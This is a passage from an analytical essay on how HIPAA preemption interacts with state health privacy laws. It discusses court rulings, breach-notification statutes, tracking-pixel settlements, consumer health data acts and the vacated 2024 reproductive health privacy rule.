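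This research supports part of the argument that states serve as laboratories, since economists learned things from the differences between state rules that they could not have learned under a uniform rule. However, this took them years, and by then the laws and the technology had often changed.

Lawmakers also have to use what researchers find, and the history of breach notification suggests they may not. Many states that required companies to report data breaches made an exception for encrypted data, which gave hospitals a reason to buy encryption software. Using data from 2005 to 2008, Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with encryption reported more data losses, particularly from fraud and missing equipment. They suggest that staff became less careful once they believed the data were safe. Some of the lost data may have been unreadable and therefore harmless, but encryption doesn't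 stop an employee who has legitimate access. Nearly every state had copied the idea of a notification law from California, yet Miller and Tucker found little connection between these laws and the number of losses. HHS's breach notification rule contains the same exception, and in 2017 Miller and Tucker were still warning that it could lead hospitals to neglect their internal controls.

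## What courts have decided about the HIPAA floor

Only a court can settle whether HIPAA overrides a particular state law. HHS declined to compare state laws with its own rule, so courts have decided the question case by case. In most of the leading cases, someone wanted medical records for another legal dispute, such as a malpractice or paternity suit. None of them began with a hospital that couldn't follow two states' laws at once.

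### A test upheld before anyone had used it

The South Carolina Medical Association, Louisiana's state medical society and several individual doctors challenged the words "more stringent" almost immediately. They argued that the phrase required subjective judgements and that anyone who judged wrongly faced fines or jail. The constitutional guarantee of due process prevents the government from punishing people under a law too unclear to follow. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge on 25 April 2003, eleven days after most organisations had to start obeying the Privacy Rule.

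In *South Carolina Medical Association v. Thompson* (2003), Judge Traxler wrote that applying HHS's criteria would take "some common sense evaluations and comparisons", but that the criteria gave fair warning of which state laws would count. Government lawyers had asked the court to wait for a concrete dispute. Traxler saw no need to wait, so the court upheld the test without applying it to any state law. The opinion's summary of the criteria omits the one about a patient's express permission, which mattered in a Maryland case the next year.

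Traxler is less convincing when he infers from Congress's failure to pass a privacy law by 1999 that Congress was satisfied with HHS's proposals, because Congress spent that year deadlocked over rival bills. The doctors then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the questions listed in the Department of Justice's brief in *South Carolina Medical Association v. HHS* concern only the power Congress gave HHS and whether HHS exceeded it. The Court declined to hear the case and never considered vagueness.

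### When a looser state law falls

The Maryland case shows how hard the test could be to apply. Rosalynn Law sued Dr. David Zuckerman, claiming that laser treatment had damaged her cervix. She also sought compensation for a later operation in which another doctor, Thomas Pinckert, put in permanent stitches to help her carry a pregnancy. Zuckerman's lawyer met Pinckert without telling her and planned to call him to testify that the operation had been elective.

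Maryland law allowed such meetings. A state statute also required providers to give the defence the relevant records in a malpractice suit, without the patient's authorisation. The Privacy Rule only permits providers to disclose them, and only after certain steps. Zuckerman's lawyer argued that a mandatory rule is stricter than a permissive one, so Maryland's should prevail.

Magistrate Judge Day disagreed in *Law v. Zuckerman* (2004). Day read a "more stringent" law as one that gives patients more control over their records, so a law that forces disclosure without consent or a court order did not qualify. The Privacy Rule therefore governed what Pinckert could tell the lawyer about the patient's health, although the two could still discuss matters such as the date of the testimony.

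Day's reading doesn't quite fit either set of rules. Some of HHS's criteria have little to do with control, such as keeping longer logs of disclosures. The Privacy Rule lets a provider answer a subpoena without the patient's agreement if the party seeking the records has tried to get a protective order confining them to the lawsuit. Day also assessed stringency without first asking whether the Maryland statute was contrary to the federal rule. By Day's own account, a doctor could obey both by disclosing what Maryland required through the federal procedure.

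The ruling narrowed the gap that lets a state weaken privacy protections by ordering a disclosure, which Zuckerman's lawyer had relied on. Day answered that disclosures for lawsuits must still meet one of the federal conditions, which are a court order, notice to the patient, or an attempt to get a protective order.

Day ruled during the trial that HIPAA did not apply, and changed position only in the written opinion. Day did not punish the lawyer, who Day thought had acted in good faith in a "less than clear area of the law", and noted that HHS's own penalty would have been mild.

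Nine years later, another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, considered a 1987 Florida statute that required nursing homes to give a former resident's records to the resident's spouse, guardian or certain others on request. Several nursing home companies had refused to give dead residents' files to people who were not "personal representatives", the Privacy Rule's term for someone with legal authority to act for a patient. The requesters complained to HHS, which sided with the homes, but Florida's health agency cited the homes for breaking state law.

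In *OPIS Management Resources LLC v. Secretary Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), the agency argued that the federal rule lets each state decide who may act for a dead patient, and that Florida's statute did this. Judge Black replied that the statute gave nobody authority to act for the patient, but let a spouse have the whole file for any reason. Black held that the statute obstructed the federal aim of keeping records confidential, so HIPAA preempted it.

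Georgia's legislature kept a widow's access to her husband's records by amending a similar law in 2006 to fit HIPAA. The amended law required a proper authorisation and let a surviving spouse sign it if the estate had no executor or administrator. Georgia's highest court upheld it in 2009. Black was confident that Florida could fix its statute too, but said that this was a job for legislators. Florida's conflict with HIPAA therefore came less from its policy than from an old statute that the state hadn't updated ten years after the federal rule took effect.

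Florida's agency argued on appeal that nursing homes could obey both laws, because the Privacy Rule allows disclosures that state law requires. Black refused to consider this argument because the agency hadn't raised it before the appeal, which left the question open. Day's answer in Maryland covers only disclosures for lawsuits, so it wouldn't settle a case like Florida's.

Other rulings are harder to predict from HHS's criteria. Day describes a 2002 case about a Louisiana law that let a court release records without a patient's consent only after holding a hearing with the patient and finding the release proper. The law seems to demand more than the Privacy Rule does, and HHS's first criterion covers laws that restrict disclosures the rule would permit. The federal court in Louisiana still found the law less stringent because it allowed records to be released without the patient's permission.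 In New Jersey, a judge found that the state's safeguards for private interviews with doctors fell short because patients had no chance to object.

### When a stricter state law does not help

A state law can be stricter than HIPAA and still fail to protect a patient. In 2004 the federal government subpoenaed the records of about 45 patients from Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago to help defend a new ban on a method of late-term abortion. A suit challenging the ban was about to go to trial in New York, and one of the hospital's doctors was a plaintiff and expert witness in it. Illinois law barred the use of such records in court even with the patients' names removed. The trial judge in Chicago ruled that the stricter Illinois law applied and cancelled the subpoena.

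The Seventh Circuit decided the government's appeal in *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004) three days after hearing it. Judge Posner's majority opinion held that Illinois could enforce its rule in state courts, and in federal courts deciding cases under state law, but not in suits under federal law. In those suits, federal rules of evidence determine what a witness may withhold, and they do not recognise a general right to keep medical records out of court. Posner doubted that HHS had meant to bring every state's stricter rule into federal discrimination, benefits and fraud cases, though he conceded that the issue was "not free from doubt".

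Posner added that HIPAA's exception for stricter state laws covers only information that could identify a patient, so it would no longer apply once the hospital had properly removed the identifying details.

The patients' records still stayed private, because ordinary federal procedure lets a judge cancel a subpoena that would do more harm than good. The government's lawyer could not explain what the records would prove, and Posner thought the women might reasonably fear being recognised. He wrote that even a patient whom nobody could recognise would suffer an invasion of privacy.

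HIPAA's floor therefore protected the Illinois law only against preemption by HIPAA, not against other federal law. A lawyer in a federal case could obtain a file that Illinois law would withhold from a lawyer in a state malpractice suit, unless the federal judge found another reason to withhold it.

The First Amendment can also defeat a strict state privacy law, although that is not preemption. Pharmacies sell data on which drugs each doctor prescribes, without the patients' names, and manufacturers use it to plan sales visits. Vermont prohibited selling this data for marketing, and prohibited drug companies from using it for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. The majority saw it as a restriction on particular speakers and messages rather than a general protection of privacy, because researchers and others could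 still use the data.

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does. A broad state privacy law is therefore more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one aimed at a single unpopular use, even though the narrow law interferes with fewer people. New Hampshire and Maine had passed laws like Vermont's, so the ruling ended an approach that had already spread to other states. Congress could not have saved it by setting a federal floor, because the First Amendment binds Congress too.

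### Who can sue

Margaret Acara sued under HIPAA after her doctor revealed her medical information while testifying in a deposition. In *Acara v. Banks* (2006), the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule that individuals cannot sue under HIPAA, agreeing with every federal trial court that had considered the question. The court reasoned that Congress's decision to give enforcement to HHS suggested that it did not want private enforcement too. The judges told Acara that she could take any state-law claims to state court.

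The defendants next argued that HIPAA had blocked those state claims too. Emily Byrne, a patient of the Avery Center in Connecticut, told the practice in October 2004 not to release her records to a former boyfriend. The following year he filed paternity suits, and the practice received a subpoena to appear in court with her file. It mailed the file to the court without telling her or contesting the subpoena, and he read it there. Byrne alleged that he then harassed her and threatened her with extortion.

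The trial judge dismissed Byrne's negligence claims as HIPAA claims under another name. Oddly, this would have let a federal privacy law take away a patient's only means of getting compensation for a loss of privacy. Connecticut's highest court reversed in 2014. According to FindLaw's text of *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology*, the court reasoned that a negligence suit doesn't stop a medical practice from obeying HIPAA and gives it another reason to do so. The court relied partly on HHS's statement in 2000 that a state right to sue does not conflict with HIPAA's penalties.

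The court also held that federal privacy rules could help show how a careful practice would have behaved, if Connecticut providers commonly followed them. It cited similar decisions from nine other states, which differ on the details. A Delaware judge, for instance, let the patient use the federal rule as a guide but would not treat a HIPAA violation as automatic proof of negligence. A Utah court refused to let a patient use HIPAA's limits on copying fees to support a claim of overcharging. Two Connecticut trial judges had earlier found that HIPAA blocked claims of this kind.

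The 2014 decision in Byrne's case left open whether Connecticut law gave patients a claim at all. The practice then argued that it did not, according to a Connecticut Bar Association column on the case, and the trial judge agreed. Byrne appealed again, and the state's highest court held that providers do owe patients a duty of confidentiality (vLex, *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics & Gynecology*). In December 2018, more than thirteen years after the practice mailed her file, a jury awarded her $853,000, according to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Improper Release of Patients Medical Records* (2019).

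When the Avery Center sent the file, HHS could have fined it $100 per violation, and none of that money would have gone to Byrne. State law supplied the compensation and most of the deterrent, without giving the practice another set of privacy rules to learn, because the jury could measure its conduct against the federal rule. A negligence suit like this one makes breaking a rule more expensive but adds few new rules, unless juries in different states come to expect different things of a careful doctor. That is possible because juries don't have to treat HIPAA as a doctor's entire duty.

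### Website tracking

The largest group of recent cases is about tracking pixels, which did not exist when HHS wrote the Privacy Rule. Many hospitals put these small pieces of code on their websites, where they report visitors' actions to companies such as Meta. Clicking to book an appointment with a cancer specialist can reveal a good deal about the visitor.

The federal rule covers some of this tracking, but its limits are in dispute. In 2022 HHS told hospitals that trackers could violate HIPAA even on pages that people read without logging in. The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas threw out that part of the guidance. Patients have sued under other laws, mostly state laws on wiretapping, contracts and invasion of privacy.

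Many hospitals have settled, for widely varying sums. Chesapeake Health Care's settlement fund is $200,000 (Passive Action, *Chesapeake Health Care Pixel Settlement*, 2026). Fairchild Medical Center in California offered $25 each to a class of roughly 1,000 people, or about $25,000 if everyone claimed (Levine, *Fairchild Medical Center Pixel Settlement*, 2026). Wellstar Health System agreed to pay $4.25 million (Levine, *Wellstar $4.25M Pixel Tracking Privacy Settlement*, 2026), and Allina Health System settled for $12.5 million (Coleman, *Allina Health System Class Action Lawsuit Settles for $12.5 Million*, 2026). Individual payments tend to be small. People who had used a Tenet Healthcare website or patient portal since 2017 could claim $16 (Aljets, *Tenet Healthcare Tracking Pixel Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

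These figures come mostly from websites that help people find settlements they can claim money from, so they leave out suits that judges dismissed or patients dropped. A settlement also doesn't establish that the hospital broke any law, since it may have paid $4.25 million only because it expected a trial to cost more.

Companies that make health apps face similar suits, although HIPAA usually doesn't apply to them. Users of Flo, an app for tracking menstrual cycles, sued over the data it shared with Google, Meta and others. Meta went to trial, and in August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that it had broken California's law against eavesdropping. A federal judge has said he will approve a $59.5 million settlement of the claims about data shared with Google, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

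The most important pending case, which could affect patients of many hospitals, is against Meta over trackers on health care providers' websites. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge in California let four classes of Facebook users proceed (Law360, *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*). The classes go back to June 2018. One covers clicks on buttons for tasks such as logging in to a patient portal, and another covers messages that identified a doctor, condition or treatment. The users rely on contract law, privacy law and a California statute on computer access, and three of the classes also bring wiretapping claims under federal and California law (Richards, 2026, *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action*). Nobody had won or agreed to any payment by early November.

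A state-law contract claim in the Meta case still depends partly on HIPAA's privacy standard, much as Byrne's negligence claim did. Meta allegedly promised its users that it would accept data only from partners with the legal right to share it, and the users say that HIPAA denied hospitals that right. The judge limited part of the California wiretapping claim to messages that people sent from California or exchanged with a provider based there, so patients elsewhere have less protection from that statute.

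A federal ceiling on health privacy law would not automatically end suits like these, because most rely on general laws that also apply to shops and banks. The result would depend on how the ceiling was worded. HHS's definition of state law includes common law, so a ceiling that used the same definition could give defendants a strong argument against negligence and privacy claims. The ceiling would not affect the federal wiretapping claims.

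### The work that stays out of court

The opinions support the view that judges could work with HIPAA's test. In *Piehl v. Saheta*, a 2013 malpractice case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland was still using Day's idea of patient control. The doctor complained that the patient's side could speak freely to the treating physicians while the defence could not, but the judge applied HIPAA anyway. In *11th Circ. Ruling Charts HIPAA Preemption Road Map*, Grande (2013) described the Florida decision as a vital tool for providers, though for preemption analyses that were "complex but necessary".

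Other documents show people working to find out what the test meant. In 2003 the head of a state advisory council asked Maryland's attorney general when the new federal rule displaced state law. The attorney general replied in *Confidentiality of Medical Records Under Maryland Law* (2003) that HIPAA leaves record holders to work out which law governs. After Day's ruling, a Maryland lawyer sought advice on dealing with a patient's later doctor, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Hotline & Opinions*. The law firm Venable called private interviews with doctors a "Gordian knot" and advised defence lawyers to notify the other side first, even in states that did not require it. Bexis (2007), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, argued that some courts had wrongly let HIPAA displace states' litigation practices.

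Uncertainty about HIPAA preemption lasted well beyond the early years. According to a JD Supra commentary on the Florida case, the principle was settled, but its application was still uncertain because state laws vary so much.

Both views can be right. A judge with lawyers on both sides and one disputed statute can usually reach an answer, but a hospital has to decide for itself about dozens of statutes, often within days of receiving a subpoena. Even a complete count of reported decisions would not measure how much work this takes. A low count could mean that the test was clear, that hospitals cautiously refused to release records, or that patients seldom had a claim worth bringing.

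The cases give some idea of which disputes a ceiling would have prevented. The Maryland and Florida disputes would probably have happened anyway, because a ceiling overrides looser state laws just as a floor does. A court would still have had to decide whether Florida's statute gave a widow authority to act for her husband. A ceiling would have prevented the argument over Illinois's stricter rule, but it could have removed that rule's protection in Illinois courts. Byrne's suit would have depended on whether Congress had preserved state remedies, which it can do with either a floor or a ceiling.

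Official answers from HHS might have saved more of the legal expense, but the Florida case suggests those answers would have needed legal force. HHS had already told the nursing homes that they were right to refuse, and the state cited them anyway. The homes had to sue the state and win twice to get an answer they could rely on.

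## What states did above and beyond the federal floor

Since HIPAA, states have added to health privacy law in two ways. Some imposed stricter duties on the hospitals, doctors and insurers that HIPAA already covers, and only these laws help test whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. Many more states regulated businesses that HIPAA never covered, such as app makers. Some laws do both, and California's data breach law is the most widely copied of them.

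### Telling people about a breach

In 2002, companies generally had no duty to tell customers that hackers had taken their data. Joe Simitian, the California legislator behind one of that year's bills, argued in his *Simitian Consumer Privacy Package* that consumers "can't defend themselves if they don't know they're at risk." The legislature agreed, and from 1 July 2003, according to CSU Bakersfield's *California SB 1386*, businesses and state agencies had to notify Californians if an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal data, or probably had. Police could ask for the notice to be delayed to protect an investigation.

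California's breach notification law did not at first cover health records. Foley & Lardner's *California Amends Notice of Security Breach Law* explains that it covered a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or an account number and its access code. Skinner, in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, describes the theft of a computer holding the Social Security numbers and health records of 500,000 people. Under California's definition, only the Social Security numbers would have triggered a notice. If the computer had held only names and health records, neither the California law nor HIPAA would then have required anyone to tell the patients.

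California closed this gap in January 2008 by adding medical and health insurance information to its breach notification law. Goodwin's *California Expands Its Data Breach Notification Law* (2008) links the change to reports of medical identity theft, the use of someone else's identity to get treatment or insurance payments. The new duty went above the federal floor for hospitals and also covered employers and other businesses that held health data HIPAA didn't regulate. The same act extended California's older medical privacy law to all companies that maintain medical information, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Law Strengthens Privacy Protections for Health Care Information*.

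flyingpenguin's *California AB 1298?*, a blog post that appears to quote a press report, names Delaware and Arkansas among the few states that covered medical data before California did. More than 40 states had passed laws inspired by California's original one, and most of them had also left out medical information.

The original law also failed to specify what a notice should contain. At a conference in March 2009, experts complained that many Californians had received letters about breaches but usually didn't know how the breach had happened, according to Joe Simitian's *News Room*. States that had imitated California's law were faster to improve on it. Joe Simitian's *SB 364*, a 2007 bill to improve the law, cited similar changes in Michigan, New Hampshire, North Carolina and New Jersey, but it did not become law. *California blazes trail again with enhanced breach alert law* (Kaplan,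 2011) reports that a new governor signed a later bill in 2011, after two vetoes.

In 2009, Congress passed HITECH, which created a federal duty for covered entities to notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of unsecured health information. The notice must explain what happened, what kinds of information the breach exposed and what patients can do to protect themselves. Congress required informative notices for health data two years before California required them for personal data in general. Covered entities must also report breaches to HHS, which publishes a list of those affecting 500 people or more.

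Breach notification is probably the clearest case in health privacy of a state idea becoming federal law, but it was a poor experiment because most states copied California before anyone had measured whether its law worked. Miller and Tucker later found little connection between such laws and the number of data losses. Notification may still help people after a breach, for instance by prompting them to watch their accounts. A duty to tell victims is easy for voters to understand and costs a state government little, which may explain its spread better than any evidence of results.

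HITECH left stricter state breach laws in force, and California already had one for hospitals. In 2008, after staff at a Los Angeles hospital had been looking up celebrities' records, the legislature gave hospitals five days to report such breaches to patients and the state. It later extended the deadline to 15 business days. A hospital that met either deadline also met the federal limit of 60 days. A federal five-day deadline would have prevented California from relaxing its rule.

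In 2009 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told a House committee that Congress should not preempt state breach laws. It cited the states' legislative innovations, according to EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011). The history supports EPIC on who acted first, but there is much less evidence on whether the innovations reduced harm.

### Texas and Hawaii go opposite ways

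Texas passed House Bill 300 in 2011, and most of it took effect in September 2012. Texas medical privacy law uses HIPAA's term "covered entity" but applies it more broadly, to almost anyone who collects, stores or comes into possession of identifiable health information, which can include a law firm or a website operator. House Bill 300 required these covered entities to train their staff in state and federal privacy law, and it restricted the sale of health information. It also raised civil penalties to as much as $250,000 for a violation committed for financial gain.

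Part of the Texas act went above HIPAA's floor. Doctors and hospitals with suitable electronic systems must give patients a copy of their records within 15 business days, or about three weeks, while HIPAA allows 30 days. A provider that meets the Texas deadline therefore also meets the federal one. The act's wide definition of a covered entity creates a different kind of burden, because a law firm that holds health records but has no other connection to health care first has to discover that the act applies to it.

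In 2013 the Texas legislature softened the training rule, giving employers 90 days instead of 60 to train new staff and dropping the requirement to repeat the training every two years. Other states did not copy Texas's wide definition as they had copied California's breach law. Texas's own later general privacy law exempts HIPAA's covered entities and their business associates, according to an August 2026 survey by the law firm Nixon Peabody.

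Researchers could have compared how long patients in Texas and neighbouring states waited for their records before and after September 2012, but no such comparison seems to have guided Texas or anyone else. Legislators changed the training rule in response to complaints about the burden, which is a kind of learning, but the change doesn't show whether the training had prevented any disclosures.

Hawaii retreated further. It had asked HHS to exempt its comprehensive health privacy law from HIPAA, but its legislature repealed that law in 2001. In 2012 the state adopted the principle that a disclosure HIPAA permits a covered entity to make also complies with state privacy law. In effect, Hawaii made HIPAA its own ceiling. Under a federal floor, a legislature that finds stricter rules too troublesome can follow the federal standard without waiting for Congress. But an insurer operating in thirty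 states gains little unless the other twenty-nine do the same.

### Attorneys general enforce the federal rule

Since 2009, HITECH has also let state attorneys general sue in federal court over HIPAA violations that harm their residents. They can seek an order to stop the conduct and damages of $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement.

Connecticut brought the first case in January 2010. Health Net, an insurer, had lost a disk drive holding information on about 446,000 people in the state and took roughly six months to tell them. Attorney General Richard Blumenthal sued under HIPAA and state law, and the company settled that July for $250,000. It also agreed to improve its security and to pay another $500,000 if anyone misused the data on the drive.

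Several states first brought a HIPAA case together in December 2018, when a dozen attorneys general sued Medical Informatics Engineering, an Indiana company. Hackers had entered its electronic records system in 2015 and taken data on about 3.9 million people. The company settled in 2019 for $900,000, which sixteen states shared, and paid HHS another $100,000. In 2020 the health insurer Anthem agreed to pay $39.5 million to a group of more than 40 attorneys general over a breach affecting nearly 79 million people. It had paid HHS $16 million in 2018, and it settled with California separately.

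Medical Informatics Engineering paid the states about 23 cents per person affected, and Anthem paid about 50 cents. The agreements also required better security, which may matter more than the money. But a settlement doesn't show whether the company complied or whether its rivals took notice.

A compliance consultant quoted in AAPC's *Case Study*, a trade article from about 2018, thought the states had stepped in because HHS was doing too little. The consultant said that HHS was reaching about a quarter as many enforcement settlements as a couple of years earlier, and that Massachusetts and New York had levied penalties in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is one consultant's impression, and fewer settlements did not necessarily mean weaker enforcement, since HHS collected its record $16 million from Anthem in the same period.

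Enforcement by attorneys general is not strong evidence for a floor, because the states were enforcing a federal standard. Congress could set a ceiling and still let fifty attorneys general enforce it, and companies would then face more enforcers but only one set of rules. But with HIPAA damages capped at $25,000 a year for each requirement, Anthem's payment is hard to explain without the state consumer protection and breach laws that the attorneys general also used. A ceiling that preempted those laws would have left the states with HIPAA's small damages, unless Congress also raised them.

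### Data outside HIPAA's reach

HIPAA usually doesn't protect pregnancy information that someone records in a phone app, though the user may assume it does. Washington State responded in 2023 with the My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024. The law firm Nixon Peabody calls it the country's first comprehensive law on consumer health data. Businesses need consent to collect or share information that they could reasonably link to a person's physical or mental health, and a separate authorisation to sell it. The act also restricts geofencing, the use of location data to detect people near a health care facility, and lets consumers sue businesses that violate it.

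The act excludes the patient information that HIPAA protects, so it covers other health data without adding to HIPAA's protections. Nevada soon passed a similar but narrower law without a private right of action. Connecticut amended its general privacy law in 2023 to protect health data and to ban geofencing around mental health, reproductive and sexual health facilities.

The first known private lawsuit under Washington's act did not come until February 2025, when a user accused Amazon of collecting location data through software inside other companies' phone apps. The plaintiff argued that the data can reveal visits to clinics. If ordinary location data counts as health data for that reason, the act covers much more than health apps.

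WilmerHale's *Key Takeaways on Healthcare Privacy in 2026* (2026), a summary of an article by one of the law firm's partners, warns that the new state laws could treat nearly all personal data as health data. It also warns that privacy protections now conflict with medical research, complete patient records and the coordination of care. The first objection fits Washington's act well, but the one about patient records is weaker there because the act exempts records that HIPAA already protects.

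Advocates think the state laws do too little. Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HIPAA*, a report for EPIC, praise Washington's protections but argue that regulating privacy one sector at a time leaves too many people exposed. They want the law to limit companies to the data needed for the service a customer requested. Neither side offers a measurement of what happened to Washington residents' data after the act took effect. A before-and-after study of what health apps transmit would be a reasonable start, and researchers could do it without the companies' cooperation.

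Most states have dealt with health data through general privacy laws. Nixon Peabody lists 23 such laws outside California, four of them not yet in force, that classify health data as sensitive. Their definitions of health data fall into three groups. Ten states cover only a diagnosis, ten cover a condition or diagnosis, and three also include medical history and treatment. At least nineteen require consent before a business processes the data, while Iowa and Utah let people opt out. A company could largely satisfy these definitions and consent rules by using the broadest definition everywhere and always asking for consent. The laws therefore differ less than their number suggests, though they also vary in other ways.

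The laws also avoid much of the conflict with HIPAA. Thirteen of the states exempt HIPAA's covered entities and business associates as organisations. California and six others exempt only the information that HIPAA protects, so a hospital there may still have to follow state law for data from its marketing website. These exemptions matter more to the choice between a floor and a ceiling than the number of laws does, because most legislatures that wrote general privacy laws chose not to add a second set of duties for hospitals, even though HIPAA's floor would have let them.

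### New York's attempt to go further

New York tried to build on Washington's model. In January 2025 its legislature passed the New York Health Information Privacy Act, which would have covered anyone physically present in the state. Businesses would have had to wait at least 24 hours before asking for consent to collect health information, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025). Violators would have faced penalties of $15,000 per violation or up to 20% of their annual revenue from New York consumers, whichever was greater, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York's NYHIPA Faces Veto Calls* (2025).

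Inside Privacy's *New York Governor Vetoes Restrictive Health Privacy Law* points out that many companies don't collect precise locations or link them to customers' accounts, so it was unclear how they would know who was in New York and therefore protected by the bill. They might have had to track people more closely to find out.

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. She objected in her veto memo that its broad definitions created "potentially significant uncertainty about the information subject to regulation" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the veto and said the bill would have raised costs and disrupted services that few New Yorkers think of as health care. Krueger and Rosenthal (2025) accused Hochul of putting Big Tech's interests first in *Statement From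 Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*. Hochul signed four AI bills within the same two weeks (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*), so she was not rejecting all technology regulation.

The sponsors returned in February 2026 with a version that dropped language business groups had long opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026). The legislature passed it in June. It is still strict. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Take two* (2026), the bill would ban all sales of health information, even with the person's consent, and limit authorisations to a year. Companies would have to answer access or deletion requests within 30 days, with no extension, and only the attorney general could enforce the act. HIPAA's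 covered entities would be exempt, but the bill would still apply to anyone physically present in New York, so the location problem remains.

The Business Council opposes the new version as well, in *S.9269 (Krueger) / A.10357 (Rosenthal)*. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports it and has asked the public to urge Hochul to sign it, in *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*.

New York's veto stopped a badly drafted copy of Washington State's law from taking effect, and the second bill seems easier to follow. But the published arguments were mostly about definitions, costs and corporate influence. Legislators could have asked what had changed in Washington, where the law had been in force for well over a year. Political pressure improved the bill without anyone needing evidence of that law's effects.

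### When a court removed a federal protection

Reproductive health shows why state laws matter when a federal protection disappears. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court returned abortion regulation to the states. HHS worried that patients would avoid care if investigators could obtain their records, so in April 2024 it issued a rule that barred covered entities from disclosing information to investigate or punish someone merely for seeking, providing or helping with lawful reproductive care.

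HIPAA's floor lets a state reduce privacy by ordering a disclosure, and the 2024 rule partly closed that gap. Suppose a Texas resident had a lawful abortion in New Mexico, and a Texas investigator sought the records to punish someone for it. Before the rule, HIPAA often allowed the hospital to comply with a proper legal demand. Under the rule, the hospital had to refuse. For many requests, it also had to get the requester's signed statement that the records were not for a forbidden purpose.

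This federal rule made hospitals study state law, because they had to decide whether care had been lawful where the patient received it. They could presume it was lawful unless they knew otherwise or the requester gave them good reason to doubt it. The presumption made the job easier, but the effect of the uniform privacy rule still varied with states' abortion laws.

According to the O'Neill Institute's *Purl's HIPAA Ruling Rolls Back Essential Reproductive Privacy Protections Nationwide*, opponents brought four lawsuits, three of them from Republican attorneys general in Missouri, Tennessee and Texas. The fourth, which decided whether the rule survived, came from Carmen Purl, a doctor who owned a walk-in clinic in Texas. Texas child protection officials asked the clinic for records ten to twelve times a year, and Purl argued that the rule interfered with the duty to report child abuse.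 The day before most organisations had to comply, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of the federal district court for northern Texas stopped HHS from enforcing the rule against Purl and the clinic (*Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, 2024).

Kacsmaryk threw out most of the rule nationwide on 18 June 2025. In *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), he relied first on the clause in HIPAA that protects state laws on reporting child abuse, disease and other public health matters. HHS had argued that the rule left doctors free to report abuse and applied only when somebody requested records, but Kacsmaryk answered that the rule's central ban contained no such limit. He also pointed to HHS's own explanation that doctors could not report abuse solely because a parent sought reproductive care for a child.

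That criticism of HHS's argument was fair, but the clause on reporting laws seems a narrow basis for striking down a rule that also covered a prosecutor's request for an adult's records. Kacsmaryk also relied on two broader grounds, holding that HHS had no authority to redefine "person" and "public health" as it did, and that Congress had not clearly given it power over so important a political question. Law360's *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* reports that experts on abuse reporting thought the ruling misread doctors' duties.

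No appeals court reviewed the reasoning. After the change of administration, HHS stopped defending the rule's legality because the department's new leadership was reviewing the rule. The cities of Columbus and Madison and the group Doctors for America asked to defend it instead, but Kacsmaryk refused in April 2025 (Leloudis, *What's the Status of the 2024 HIPAA Final Rule Regarding Reproductive Health?*, 2025). They appealed, and in September the Department of Justice (2025) told the appeals court that the government had not appealed and would not file a brief. The cities and doctors then dropped their appeal, and the court dismissed it (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Appeals Dropped of Decision Vacating HIPAA Reproductive Health Privacy Rule*, 2025).

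Covered entities had therefore prepared for a rule that bound most of them for less than six months. The lawsuit includes a rare estimate of the cost to a small clinic. Purl estimated $100 to $300 per person for online training and $1,385 for closing the clinic for an hour. With about 18 staff, the total would be between $3,200 and $6,800, not counting Purl's own time. The government called the estimates unsupported, and the judge needed to find only that there would be some cost. Even so, the episode shows that federal rules can be unstable too, and that changing them can cost money even for a clinic in a single state.

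State protections stayed in force. Since 2022, California has barred health care providers from releasing abortion records in response to demands based on other states' laws that interfere with abortion rights. HIPAA permits this law because it sets only a minimum standard. New York strengthened its protections for reproductive and gender-affirming care in December 2025, the same night Governor Hochul vetoed the health data bill, according to NYCLU's *Gov. Hochul Signs Shield Law, Vetoes Integral Hospital Transparency*.

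State laws only partly replace the federal rule. If a California hospital sends a patient's file to a doctor in Texas for later treatment, California has little control over what the Texas doctor must hand over. The 2024 rule would have bound both the hospital and the doctor. But if Congress had banned stricter state privacy laws and relied on HHS to protect patients, the ruling could have left Californians with neither state nor federal protection.

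Texas's own lawsuit went further than Purl's. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, it challenged the original Privacy Rule of 2000 as well as the 2024 changes, and the judge paused the case in January 2025 at both sides' request. A complete victory for Texas would have removed the federal floor, leaving patients with whatever medical privacy laws their states had kept, which in Texas included the strict 2011 law.

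## Health data rules where federal law is uniform

Two sets of federal health care rules can override stricter state laws, which makes them closer to a ceiling than HIPAA's privacy rules are. HIPAA's standards for electronic billing gave insurers, hospitals and doctors one national format for claims. ERISA, the 1974 law on employee benefits, keeps states from regulating much of what employers' health plans do. The billing standards probably saved money, although insurers applied them so differently that Congress ordered a second set of rules. ERISA spared employers some paperwork but deprived states of much of the data they used to study health care prices.

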